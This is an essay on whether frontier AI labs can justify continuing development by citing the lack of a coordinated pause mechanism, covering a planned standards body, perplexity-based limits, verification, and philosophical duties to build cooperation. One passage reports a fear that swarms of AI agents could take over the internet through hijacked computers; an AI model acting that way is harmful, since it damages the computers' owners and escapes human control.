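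The joint safety body planned by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would turn the companies' safety promises into specific, testable standards, and might help developers check models before release. *গুগল, ওপেনএআই ও অ্যানথ্রপিকের যৌথ এআই নিরাপত্তা সংস্থা গঠনের উদ্যোগ*, a summary of the plan in the Bangladeshi newspaper Prothom Alo, adds that the companies had not decided whether the body would test models itself. They had approached two former White House officials, Sriram Krishnan and Arati Prabhakar, about running it. The people behind the plan doubted that the government's own testing centre had the skills and money to examine the most advanced models.

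A body that only writes standards could help a pause by settling what counts as a large training run or a failed danger test, definitions that coordinated pausing lacked. A body that also ran the tests could act as a common verifier, confirming to each lab that the others had stopped while keeping their secrets private.

The companies are copying the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes rules for American brokers. FINRA can fine firms or expel them, and expulsion is a serious threat because the law requires most brokerages that deal with the public to belong. A federal agency also oversees FINRA. SAFA as planned would have neither legally required membership nor federal oversight. A lab that disliked a ruling could leave and lose only some reputation. The founders could sign contracts that penalize leaving, but a contract among rivals to limit their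 own work would worry antitrust lawyers.

Still, a voluntary body could do a lot for labs in an assurance game, where verification is enough for them to cooperate. But Meta opposes the project, so unless Zuckerberg changes his mind, the body could start with at most four of the five labs.

### A shared measure of capability

Alongside Pachocki's proposal for common limits, described earlier, OpenAI published its own figures, which are more useful than the proposal itself. He acknowledged that they gave competitors a clearer picture of where the company stood, but wrote that the urgency of shared safety measures outweighed that concern.

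The figures are for log-perplexity, the average negative logarithm of the probability that a model gave to each token that actually came next in a text. Better models score lower. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 on OpenAI's main test set and GPT-4 about 0.91. A later model, at about 0.76, began to solve open mathematics problems. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability given to the right token rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%.

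Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at around 0.68 to 0.70, where that probability reaches about half. The gap between this range and 0.76 is about the same as the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. He thinks AI could drive fundamental advances in training methods as soon as 2027, according to *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026). Labs may not have long to agree on the first limit if they want it to come before models reach that range.

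He suggested that before crossing the limit, labs should, for example, develop a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, the practice of having people or software read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. That requirement would be a better rule for restarting than Anthropic's delay or OpenAI's pauses had, because outsiders could test whether a new monitor worked.

Labs can't yet compare their scores. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do, which lowers their perplexity per token. Suppose two labs' models predict a passage equally well, with a total score of 80. If the first lab's model divides the passage into 100 tokens and the second's divides it into 125, they score 0.80 and 0.64 per token. A limit of 0.70 would stop the second lab and let the first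 continue. The labs could solve this by scoring per character instead of per token and testing every model on the same text. An independent party, such as the standards body, would have to keep that text out of all the labs' training data.

A second problem is that perplexity reflects pretraining and misses most of what a model learns afterwards. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores although OpenAI made them almost three years apart. Most of the progress between them came from later training and from teaching models to reason at length, so a limit on perplexity alone would have allowed nearly all of it. Pachocki anticipated this by also basing the limits on "other measurements", but did not say which. Mowshowitz quotes a METR employee who, speaking personally, still preferred perplexity to computing power as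 a basis for pacing, because much of the recent acceleration has come from using computing power more efficiently.

OpenAI measured perplexity on text from its private code, so no one else can reproduce the figures. Anthropic let METR see its evidence but then redacted most of the strongest parts. A rival deciding whether to slow down would want figures that were both published and checked by an outsider, and neither company has supplied them. Anthropic's FlashProve, a prototype for proving which model gave an answer, is a partial exception because Anthropic released the code, so a rival could examine it without trusting Anthropic or its evaluators.

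No other developer had publicly agreed to Pachocki's limits when he published them. Altman suggested that perplexity could help fulfil the White House accord, in which, he said, labs had agreed to establish standards. That would be a good use for the accord, since Google, Meta and SpaceXAI would be asked whether they agree to the limits, as well as Anthropic.

The table compares the main steps against the seven terms that a usable pledge needs.

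| Step | Whom it restrains | Terms it settles | Terms it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul promises, 2024 | 16 companies, each judging itself | Parties; activity limited | Common trigger, verifier, deadline, breach, restart |
| Anthropic's embedded evaluators | Anthropic | Verifier | The rest, since the evaluators check the work without limiting it |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Anthropic | Trigger; activity limited; restart after 14 days | Named verifier, breach |
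| Anthropic's pretraining delay | Anthropic | Activity limited; review in January | Named verifier, breach, test for restarting |
| OpenAI's September pause | OpenAI | Trigger; activity limited | Verifier, deadline, breach, test for restarting |
| Meta's delay of Muse | Meta | Activity limited | The rest |
| White House accord | Six companies, each separately | Parties; an auditor for each, due by the end of December | Trigger, activity limited, breach, restart |
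| Paris call | Ten companies, each separately | Parties; shutdown in principle | Trigger, verifier, deadline, breach, restart |
| Planned standards body | Nobody yet; later its members | Three founding companies | The rest |
| Pachocki's common limits | Nobody yet; later the labs that agree | Type of trigger; type of test for continuing | Parties, level of the limit, verifier, deadline, breach |

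## Whether waiting without building defeats the coordination reply

By early December the labs had settled few of the terms a joint pause would need. This proves little by itself, since rivals take time to agree and the labs had endorsed slowing down only in September. But some labs cite the lack of an agreement as their reason for carrying on, and it is fair to ask whether they can still cite it if they have done little to bring one about.

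### The argument

1. A lab says that it would slow down only if its rivals did too.
2. The rivals say the same, so no slowdown starts unless someone builds a mechanism, meaning terms that the labs can sign and a way to check that they are keeping them.
3. The lab could help to build that mechanism for far less than a pause would cost it.
4. It has not made an effort in proportion to the danger it describes.
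5. So the coordination reply does not justify the lab in carrying on.

The fifth step follows from the other four only if we also assume that someone who could easily help remove an obstacle, and hasn't tried to, can't use it as an excuse. The first four steps are claims about the industry that new facts could overturn, but this assumption is a moral claim and needs its own defence.

Labs have said things close to the first step. Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026), which is critical of the idea, quotes a June post in which Anthropic said that slowing AI effectively, if it were possible, "would likely be a good thing". Jack Clark and Marina Favaro, who heads the company's research institute, wrote the post. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), they wanted labs to be able to verify that rivals around the world had stopped.

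### Three conclusions that are easy to confuse

The harshest conclusion is a claim about motives, that the lab is insincere. On this view, it wouldn't slow down even if its rivals did, and it talks about coordination because talking requires no sacrifice.

Another objection is that the lab's policy prevents the coordination mechanism it says it is waiting for. If five labs wait for a mechanism and none builds one, no mechanism appears, and each lab's waiting is part of the reason. This objection is about the policy's effects, so it could be true even of a lab run by honest people.

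The mildest is that the lab can no longer fairly use the missing mechanism as an excuse. This affects only how the lab can defend itself.

One of these conclusions can hold without another. If the law forbade labs even to discuss verification, their waiting would still keep the mechanism from existing, but they would have a good excuse. If one lab did all the work while another did nothing, the idle lab wouldn't be preventing the mechanism, but it would be in a poor position to complain in the meantime that there wasn't one. A lab could also lose the excuse through neglect, without having lied.

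### What inaction implies about sincerity

A lab is sincere, in the sense used here, if it would slow down once its rivals verifiably did. Suppose, using invented figures, that an observer thinks a lab is as likely to be sincere as not. The observer also thinks a sincere lab would fail to help build a mechanism 30% of the time, perhaps because it thought the effort was hopeless or its lawyers were nervous, and an insincere lab would fail to help 90% of the time.

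In a hypothetical group of 200 such labs, half are sincere. If 30 of the sincere labs and 90 of the insincere ones build nothing, then 30 of the 120 labs that build nothing are sincere, or 25%. Seeing a lab build nothing should therefore lower the observer's estimate of the probability that it is sincere from 50% to 25%, which is a large change but far from proof of insincerity.

The answer depends heavily on what the observer believed beforehand. Someone who began 80% sure that the lab was sincere would still be 57% sure after seeing it build nothing. If sincere labs failed to build 70% of the time instead of 30%, an observer who started at even odds would end up 44% sure. Sincere labs might well fail often, since a lab that believed it was the most careful could sincerely think that staying ahead was safer than any agreement it could help write.

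Building something is also evidence of sincerity. With the original figures, 70 sincere labs and 10 insincere ones build, so a lab that builds is 88% likely to be sincere. But labs also get good publicity from paying for safety. If half of the insincere labs built something for the publicity, the figure would fall to 58%. The cheaper and more popular the work is, the worse it looks for a lab to do none of it, and the weaker the evidence of sincerity when a lab does some.

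Rival labs can make the same calculation, so how sincere a lab appears affects whether its policy works. In the earlier assurance example, a lab pauses only if it is two thirds confident that its rival will too. If a lab builds nothing, its rival sees at most a 25% chance that the lab would pause, and keeps racing. If the lab builds something and the rival doesn't dismiss this as publicity, that chance could be as high as 88%, and the rival might stop. An honest lab that builds nothing therefore looks the same as a dishonest one to the rivals whose trust it needs.

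### How a true statement can be a bad excuse

"Pausing alone would not help" can be true and still fail as an excuse. Many house sale contracts let the buyer withdraw if no bank will provide a mortgage. American courts generally won't let buyers use that clause if they never applied for a mortgage, even when they can't pay without one, because the clause protects people who tried to get a mortgage and failed.

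The comparison is limited because the buyer made a promise to the seller, while the labs haven't promised the public that they will pause. Losing the case wouldn't get the buyer a mortgage, and a lab that loses its excuse doesn't thereby gain a good reason to pause alone, since a lone pause might still achieve very little. The lab does become answerable for the missing mechanism, and it still owes the effort to build one. It may also have other reasons to carry on, such as the medical benefits of AI, which this argument doesn't rebut.

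The philosopher G. A. Cohen gave a more disturbing example in his lectures *Incentives, Inequality, and Community* (1991). Someone argues that children should be with their parents, that a kidnapper won't return this child unless he is paid, and that the parents should therefore pay. The argument sounds reasonable from a family friend but outrageous from the kidnapper, because the kidnapper himself makes it true that the child won't come back without the money.

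A lab that says "the others won't stop" is in a milder version of this position. When its rivals say the same thing, it is one of the others, so its conduct helps make their statement true. But it doesn't control what the other labs do, whereas the kidnapper could end the matter by himself. A safety researcher with no influence over any lab can say that pausing alone wouldn't help and merely be describing the world, but when a chief executive says it, people can reasonably ask what he has done about it.

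### Duties to make cooperation possible

In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes argued that people living without a government would all be safer if they all gave up their freedom to attack one another, but that anyone who behaved well while nobody else did would "make himself a prey to others". His second law of nature therefore requires people to be willing to give up that freedom only "when others are so too". Up to this point, his argument matches the coordination reply.

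But Hobbes's first law of nature requires everyone to seek peace "as far as he has hope of obtaining it". People who can't trust their neighbours needn't disarm alone, but they must still work towards conditions in which everyone could disarm. A lab that followed Hobbes could refuse to stop by itself, but it would have to work towards a joint pause rather than simply wait for one.

The word "hope" allows an exception, since a lab that saw no chance of an agreement would owe nothing. A lab could arguably claim there is no chance of an agreement that includes China, but that is much harder to claim about an agreement among the American labs after four of them endorsed a slower pace in September.

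In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls held that people have a natural duty to comply with just institutions that exist, and to help establish just ones that don't when they can do so "without too much cost to ourselves". Pausing alone might well be too great a sacrifice for a lab by this standard, while helping to design a way of verifying pauses probably wouldn't be. Rawls had in mind the main institutions of a society, so extending his duty to an agreement among five companies takes some argument. The agreement would also have to be just, which would rule out a pact that the leading labs had designed to keep smaller rivals out.

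Rawls's duty applies to people, and a lab is a company. Collins and Lawford-Smith (2016), in *Collectives' and individuals' obligations*, argue that groups can have the same kinds of obligation as individuals, and that these carry as much weight when a group decides what it ought to do overall as they do for an individual. A reader who rejects this could instead apply the duty to chief executives and directors.

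No single lab can carry out a joint pause, and the labs have no common organisation that could. If agents have duties only to do what they can, it may seem that nobody has a duty to bring the pause about. In *Collectives' Duties and Collectivisation Duties* (2013), Stephanie Collins argued that in cases of this kind each agent has a duty to take steps towards forming a group that could act. Once the group exists, the duty to act falls on the group.

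Suppose several strangers on a beach see a swimmer in trouble whom they can reach only by forming a human chain. None of them has a duty to rescue her alone, because none of them can, but each has a duty to start organising the chain, or at least to hold out a hand to the next person. Someone who just stands there explaining that one person couldn't reach her is behaving badly, even though the explanation is correct.

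In a later chapter, *Beyond individualism*, Collins (2019) argues that signaling a willingness to coordinate is itself a duty for individuals when they could do more good together than separately. The chapter concerns individuals, but a lab could send the same signal with very little effort.

Her 2019 book, reviewed by Gendreau (2020) in *Group Duties*, divides groups by how organised they are. People who merely find themselves in the same situation should each do the best they can, given what they expect the others to do. People who share a goal but have no way of making decisions together should each do their part, presuming that the others will do theirs. Only a group with a shared goal and a procedure for making decisions can have duties of its own.

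The coordination reply suits parties who are merely in the same situation. If the labs came to share a goal when their leaders endorsed pacing, Collins's scheme would require each to do its part without first demanding proof that the others would do theirs. That seems too much to ask of a lab that could lose its lead by guessing wrong. Schwenkenbecher, in *The Epistemology of Group Duties*, doubts that real groups fit such neat categories and would start from what the members know, which is probably a better guide here. A lab can learn from a few public endorsements that its rivals are willing to talk about slowing down, though not that they would stop. That is enough to create a duty to find out more.

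Elizabeth Cripps took a similar position on climate change in *Climate Change and the Moral Agent* (2013). She distinguished three kinds of duty that people might have when many of them together cause serious harm and no institution exists to prevent it. Mimicking duties are to do what a fair joint scheme would require if it existed, which for climate change might mean cutting one's own emissions. Direct duties are to reduce the harm or help its victims. Promotional duties, which she gave priority, are to try to bring the joint scheme about. For a lab, slowing down alone would be mimicking, safety research would be direct, and building a mechanism for coordination would be promotional.

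All these writers agree that being unable to do something alone doesn't end a person's responsibility for it. They differ on how much sacrifice that responsibility can require. Collins's *How Much Can We Ask of Collective Agents?* goes furthest, arguing that an obligation can never be too demanding for a business, a state or a nonprofit. In her view, such a group can complain that it is unable to do what people ask, or that doing it would harm third parties, but not that the task frustrates its own deepest preferences. Many people will find that too strong, because a company's losses eventually reach its employees and shareholders. The argument against waiting needs only Rawls's weaker condition.

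### Labs that do not want a pause

The objection that labs wait for a pause without helping to build one can't apply to a lab that never wanted a pause. Amodei has called a pause undesirable, and Altman has backed only pacing, so neither can be faulted for failing to build a full pause.

This objection works, but it leaves such a lab without the coordination reply. The lab can't truthfully say that it isn't pausing because its rivals wouldn't join, since it wouldn't pause even if they did. It has to directly defend its decision to continue, for instance by arguing that it can build AI safely. That claim is much more contestable than the observation that stopping alone is futile, and the public would gain from hearing the argument.

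Anthropic's position is the hardest to interpret. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described it as the first frontier lab to call explicitly for a globally coordinated "pause" mechanism, yet by November its chief executive was arguing against pausing. The two positions are compatible if Anthropic wants a way to pause but does not want to pause now. In that case, it should be willing to help build the mechanism before a pause is needed.

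The argument also applies to slowing down instead of pausing. It covers a lab that wants its rivals to slow down with it but does little to arrange this.

Meta is in neither position. Zuckerberg has suggested that the industry doesn't need a joint slowdown, so he isn't using the coordination reply. Critics can argue that he is wrong about the danger, but not that he is waiting for coordination he has refused to build.

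### Whether a slowdown could start without a mechanism

One lab's example might also start a slowdown. *What if Anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities*, a post on the forum LessWrong, imagines the company stopping capabilities work for three months, putting everything into safety and giving outsiders ways to verify this. The post argues that the pause would put enormous pressure on OpenAI and Google DeepMind, because Altman and Hassabis have both said something like "if the others stop, we would stop". It calls the scenario highly speculative.

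Readers of similar scenarios have objected that if a lab stopped without publishing any evidence of danger, other companies and governments might find the pause baffling. One commenter thought Anthropic would first have to show that its own fixes had failed and that its rivals' models had the same faults.

These doubts make it less likely that an example would be enough, but they don't rule it out. The claim should therefore be that a slowdown is unlikely to start without a mechanism, not that it can't. This weaker claim is enough for the argument, since a lab can't excuse itself by pointing out that a rival might stop by surprise. The LessWrong scenario also relies on verification. Without it, rivals who had said they would stop could reply that nobody had shown them that Anthropic had stopped.

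### How cheap building would be

In the earlier assurance example, a lab that pauses alone ends up 2 worse off than if it had raced, and a joint pause is worth 2 more to it than a joint race. Suppose that helping to build a mechanism leaves the lab 0.04 worse off, a fiftieth of the loss from pausing alone. Helping is then worthwhile if it raises the chance of a joint pause by more than 2 percentage points, so a lab that sincerely wanted a joint pause would have to be very pessimistic about the effect of its help to refuse.

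The cost is probably small by the standards of these companies. Alaga and Schuett designed their coordinated pausing scheme between the two of them, with little earlier work to draw on beyond a few informal forum posts. Testing instruments in working data centres would cost much more, but even $100 million a year would be only about an eighth of one percent of what Anthropic raised when it went public.

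Money may be the smallest part of what a lab would give up to help build a monitoring system for a pause. The engineers best able to find holes in the system are also the ones the lab most wants for its own research, and testers would see things the lab would rather keep private. A working system would also make it harder for the lab to refuse a pause, though no lab would publicly list that as a drawback. Making refusal harder is the purpose of the system for a lab that sincerely wants coordination, so a lab that counted it as a drawback wouldn't really be waiting for coordination.

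Someone might object that building a mechanism is also a joint project, so each lab could give the coordination reply again and say that it would help if the others did. But while a lab that pauses alone may achieve nothing, a lab that publishes a good test of a chip monitor gives everyone something they can use, whether or not they contributed. Each lab might still prefer that another one paid. That would explain why nobody builds, but it is ordinary free-riding, which a lab can hardly offer as a justification.

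### Whether governments should build it instead

The most serious objection to the claim that labs should help is that the job belongs to governments. Labs can't compel a holdout to join or search a rival's premises, and Hobbes thought that only a sovereign could give people the security they needed to disarm. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published in September, calls for national and international standards, common measurements and ways of reporting incidents, and has a section headed "The United States should lead". Amodei also wants a law, so that every lab has to comply.

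They are right that a voluntary mechanism would be weaker than a legal one, but that doesn't mean labs should leave building a mechanism to governments. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. If legislation moves that slowly compared with AI, a lab that waits for it is knowingly choosing a very long wait.

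Private groups have done this kind of work before. In 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental nonprofit, and the Soviet Academy of Sciences set up earthquake monitors near the main Soviet nuclear test site in Kazakhstan to show that foreigners could detect underground tests there. The American government was then sceptical of a complete test ban and hadn't asked for the project. Two years later the two governments ran a joint experiment in which each measured an explosion at the other's test site. Relations had improved for many other reasons, so the private project doesn't fully explain the joint experiment. But it gave officials a working example to argue about, and the scientists could do it without the power to sign a treaty.

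Lobbying is a fair way for a lab to do its share, and Cripps's promotional duties are largely political. Lobbying counts for more when it is specific, as when a lab gives an agency draft definitions or recordings of real training runs, or supports bills that would bind it. A lab that asks for a government mechanism in general but opposes each one a legislature proposes is still only waiting. Antitrust law may block labs from signing a pause, but it does little to stop a lab from working on verification, so it excuses little beyond not signing.

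### Effort that nobody sees

Companies negotiate in private, and the labs' working group on a standards body had met several times before the press reported it. An outsider who sees no building may therefore be missing it. Suppose that in the Bayesian example half of the labs that build something do so in secret. Of the 100 sincere labs, 30 build nothing and 35 build secretly, so 65 appear to do nothing. Of the 100 insincere labs, 95 appear to do nothing. A lab that appears to do nothing then has a 41% chance of being sincere, instead of 25%.

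Secrecy is therefore a good answer to the charge of insincerity, but it does less to answer the charge that waiting prevents coordination. The mechanism is meant to reassure rivals, and work they don't know about can't reassure them. A lab could keep the details from the public as long as the other labs knew enough to be reassured. It could also announce that the work exists and let an embedded evaluator confirm it.

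Labs can begin privately and still reassure a rival. A commenter on an AI safety forum suggested a button that chief executives could press to show that they weren't worried enough to pause alone but would talk about a pause with anyone who felt the same. The system would connect executives only if at least two had pressed it, and nobody would learn that a lab had pressed it alone, so pressing it would risk very little. A government or nonprofit would have to run it, probably with antitrust lawyers present from the start of the conversation. The button would only start a conversation, but it would remove the excuse that nobody knows whether the others are interested.

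### Whether the steps of 2026 are enough

The claim that the labs have not made a proportionate effort is the hardest to judge, partly because nobody has said what would be proportionate. One possible standard is the danger the lab describes. In September Amodei worried that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers, causing perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If the damage were $300 billion, work that reduced its probability by a tenth of a percentage point would be worth $300 million to society. A lab that believed this and spent a few million on coordination would be spending too little, though its shareholders might disagree, since most of the damage would fall on other people.

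In April, Grace said of the chief executives that she didn't feel "they are bringing their A game to this". She noted that they include a Diplomacy world team champion, which is a reasonable point to raise when they say that coordination is too hard. Some real building has happened since then. Anthropic has embedded evaluators and an open prototype for proving which model gave an answer. In June it also planned to convene officials, scientists, civil society groups and its competitors to discuss how a pause mechanism might work, according to a summary from Fudan University. Scientific American found at the time that the company had given few specifics beyond a loose comparison with treaties on intermediate-range missiles.

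The labs' defenders also cite the times labs have held themselves back as proof that they aren't just waiting. Amodei says that his company has many times given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. Mowshowitz agrees that it sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing, but adds that at other times it doesn't.

Costly restraint is good evidence of sincerity. Suppose a sincere lab is three times as likely as an insincere one to accept an expensive delay. An observer who had put the chance of sincerity at 25% should then raise it back to 50%. But the steps have less to do with the excuse than they may seem to, because a lone delay is mimicking, in Cripps's terms. Anthropic is doing alone some of what a joint scheme would require, which does little to bring the scheme closer. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*,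 Amodei also presents the steps as experiments, not permanent commitments, so a rival can't rely on them lasting. The embedded evaluators are different because they restrain Anthropic a little and could also verify a pause.

Lone restraint also complicates the coordination reply. A lab that thinks a six-week delay is worthwhile can't think that slowing alone is useless. Its position must be that slowing alone helps up to the point where the lost ground outweighs the gain. That may be true, but outsiders can dispute where that point lies, and OpenAI seems to accept that rules would move it, since it argues that cautious labs fall behind without them.

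On this evidence, the claim about effort is weakest against Anthropic, which has built something that a joint slowdown could use. Google DeepMind and OpenAI have helped to plan a standards body, and OpenAI has offered a measure of capability, though both projects are unfinished. It is fairer to count from January, when Hassabis said he would favour a joint pause, than from the September endorsements, because eleven weeks is too short a time to expect much more. SpaceXAI has done the least of the labs that endorsed pacing, as far as outsiders can tell. But none of the four has taken the easiest step, which is to say publicly which rivals would have to do what before it slowed down.

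### Three imagined labs

Three hypothetical labs of similar size give the same reply when critics ask them to pause. The first lab only talks about coordination. Its chief executive gives speeches in favour of it, signs open letters and tells Congress that no company can stop alone.

The second lab pays $100 million a year into an independent fund for verification research. It gives outside researchers power recordings from a real training run, challenges them to detect training that its engineers have hidden, and lets them publish what they find. It doesn't say what it would do if the verification tools worked.

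The third lab publishes a signed pledge to start no pretraining for 90 days from 1 April if at least three of four named rivals sign the same text by 1 March. An evaluator the signatories have chosen together will check the computing logs and report only whether each lab is complying. If the evaluator finds a breach, the other labs may resume at once. Otherwise, they all resume on the 91st day. The lab shows the text to the Justice Department before publishing it, since even an offer to rivals carries some legal risk.

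| | Only talks | Funds verification | Signs a conditional pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost before any rival acts | Almost nothing | $100 million a year, engineers' time and some secrets | Legal advice and some legal risk |
| Chance that it is sincere, on the invented figures | 25% | 88%, or 58% if insincere labs often build for publicity | Depends on whether the pledge could really take effect |
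| What it adds | Publicity | Tools that nobody has yet promised to use | Terms that rivals may not yet be able to check |
| Can it plead the missing mechanism? | No | For a time | Yes, if the named rivals refuse fair terms |

A lab that only talks about coordination could be sincere, and in the invented figures a quarter of such labs are. But it can't use the lack of a coordination mechanism as an excuse for not pausing, because it hasn't tried to build one, just as a house buyer who never applied for a mortgage can't blame the lack of one for not buying.

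A lab that funds verification research can defend itself with the coordination reply while that research is under way, because it is trying to remove the obstacle it cites. The defence weakens as the tools improve. Research can always continue for another year, but a lab that had a usable way to check its rivals and still didn't offer them a coordinated pause would have no better defence than a lab that only talks about coordination.

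The coordination reply is strongest for a lab whose pledge has failed. Suppose that only one rival has signed by 1 March. The lab can then say exactly who refused, what they refused and when. Racing on may still be a bad idea for other reasons. The lab could also have chosen terms that it knew its rivals would reject, so outsiders would have to ask whether the terms were fair.

A signed pledge also has limits. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a report that OpenAI broke a commitment to give 20% of the computing power it had secured to a team working on the alignment of superintelligence. A rival that remembered this would want more than a signature, and would have to rely on the kind of tools that the funding lab is paying for. A lab that wanted a joint slowdown would therefore do best to combine the pledge with such tools. It could start with the pledge, which costs much less and takes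 effect only if enough others sign.

The pledge would also change the position of rival labs. Until someone publishes one, each lab can claim that it would slow down if the others did, and nobody can test the claim. Once one is published, a rival that made this claim would have to sign the pledge or explain which terms it objected to and propose better ones.
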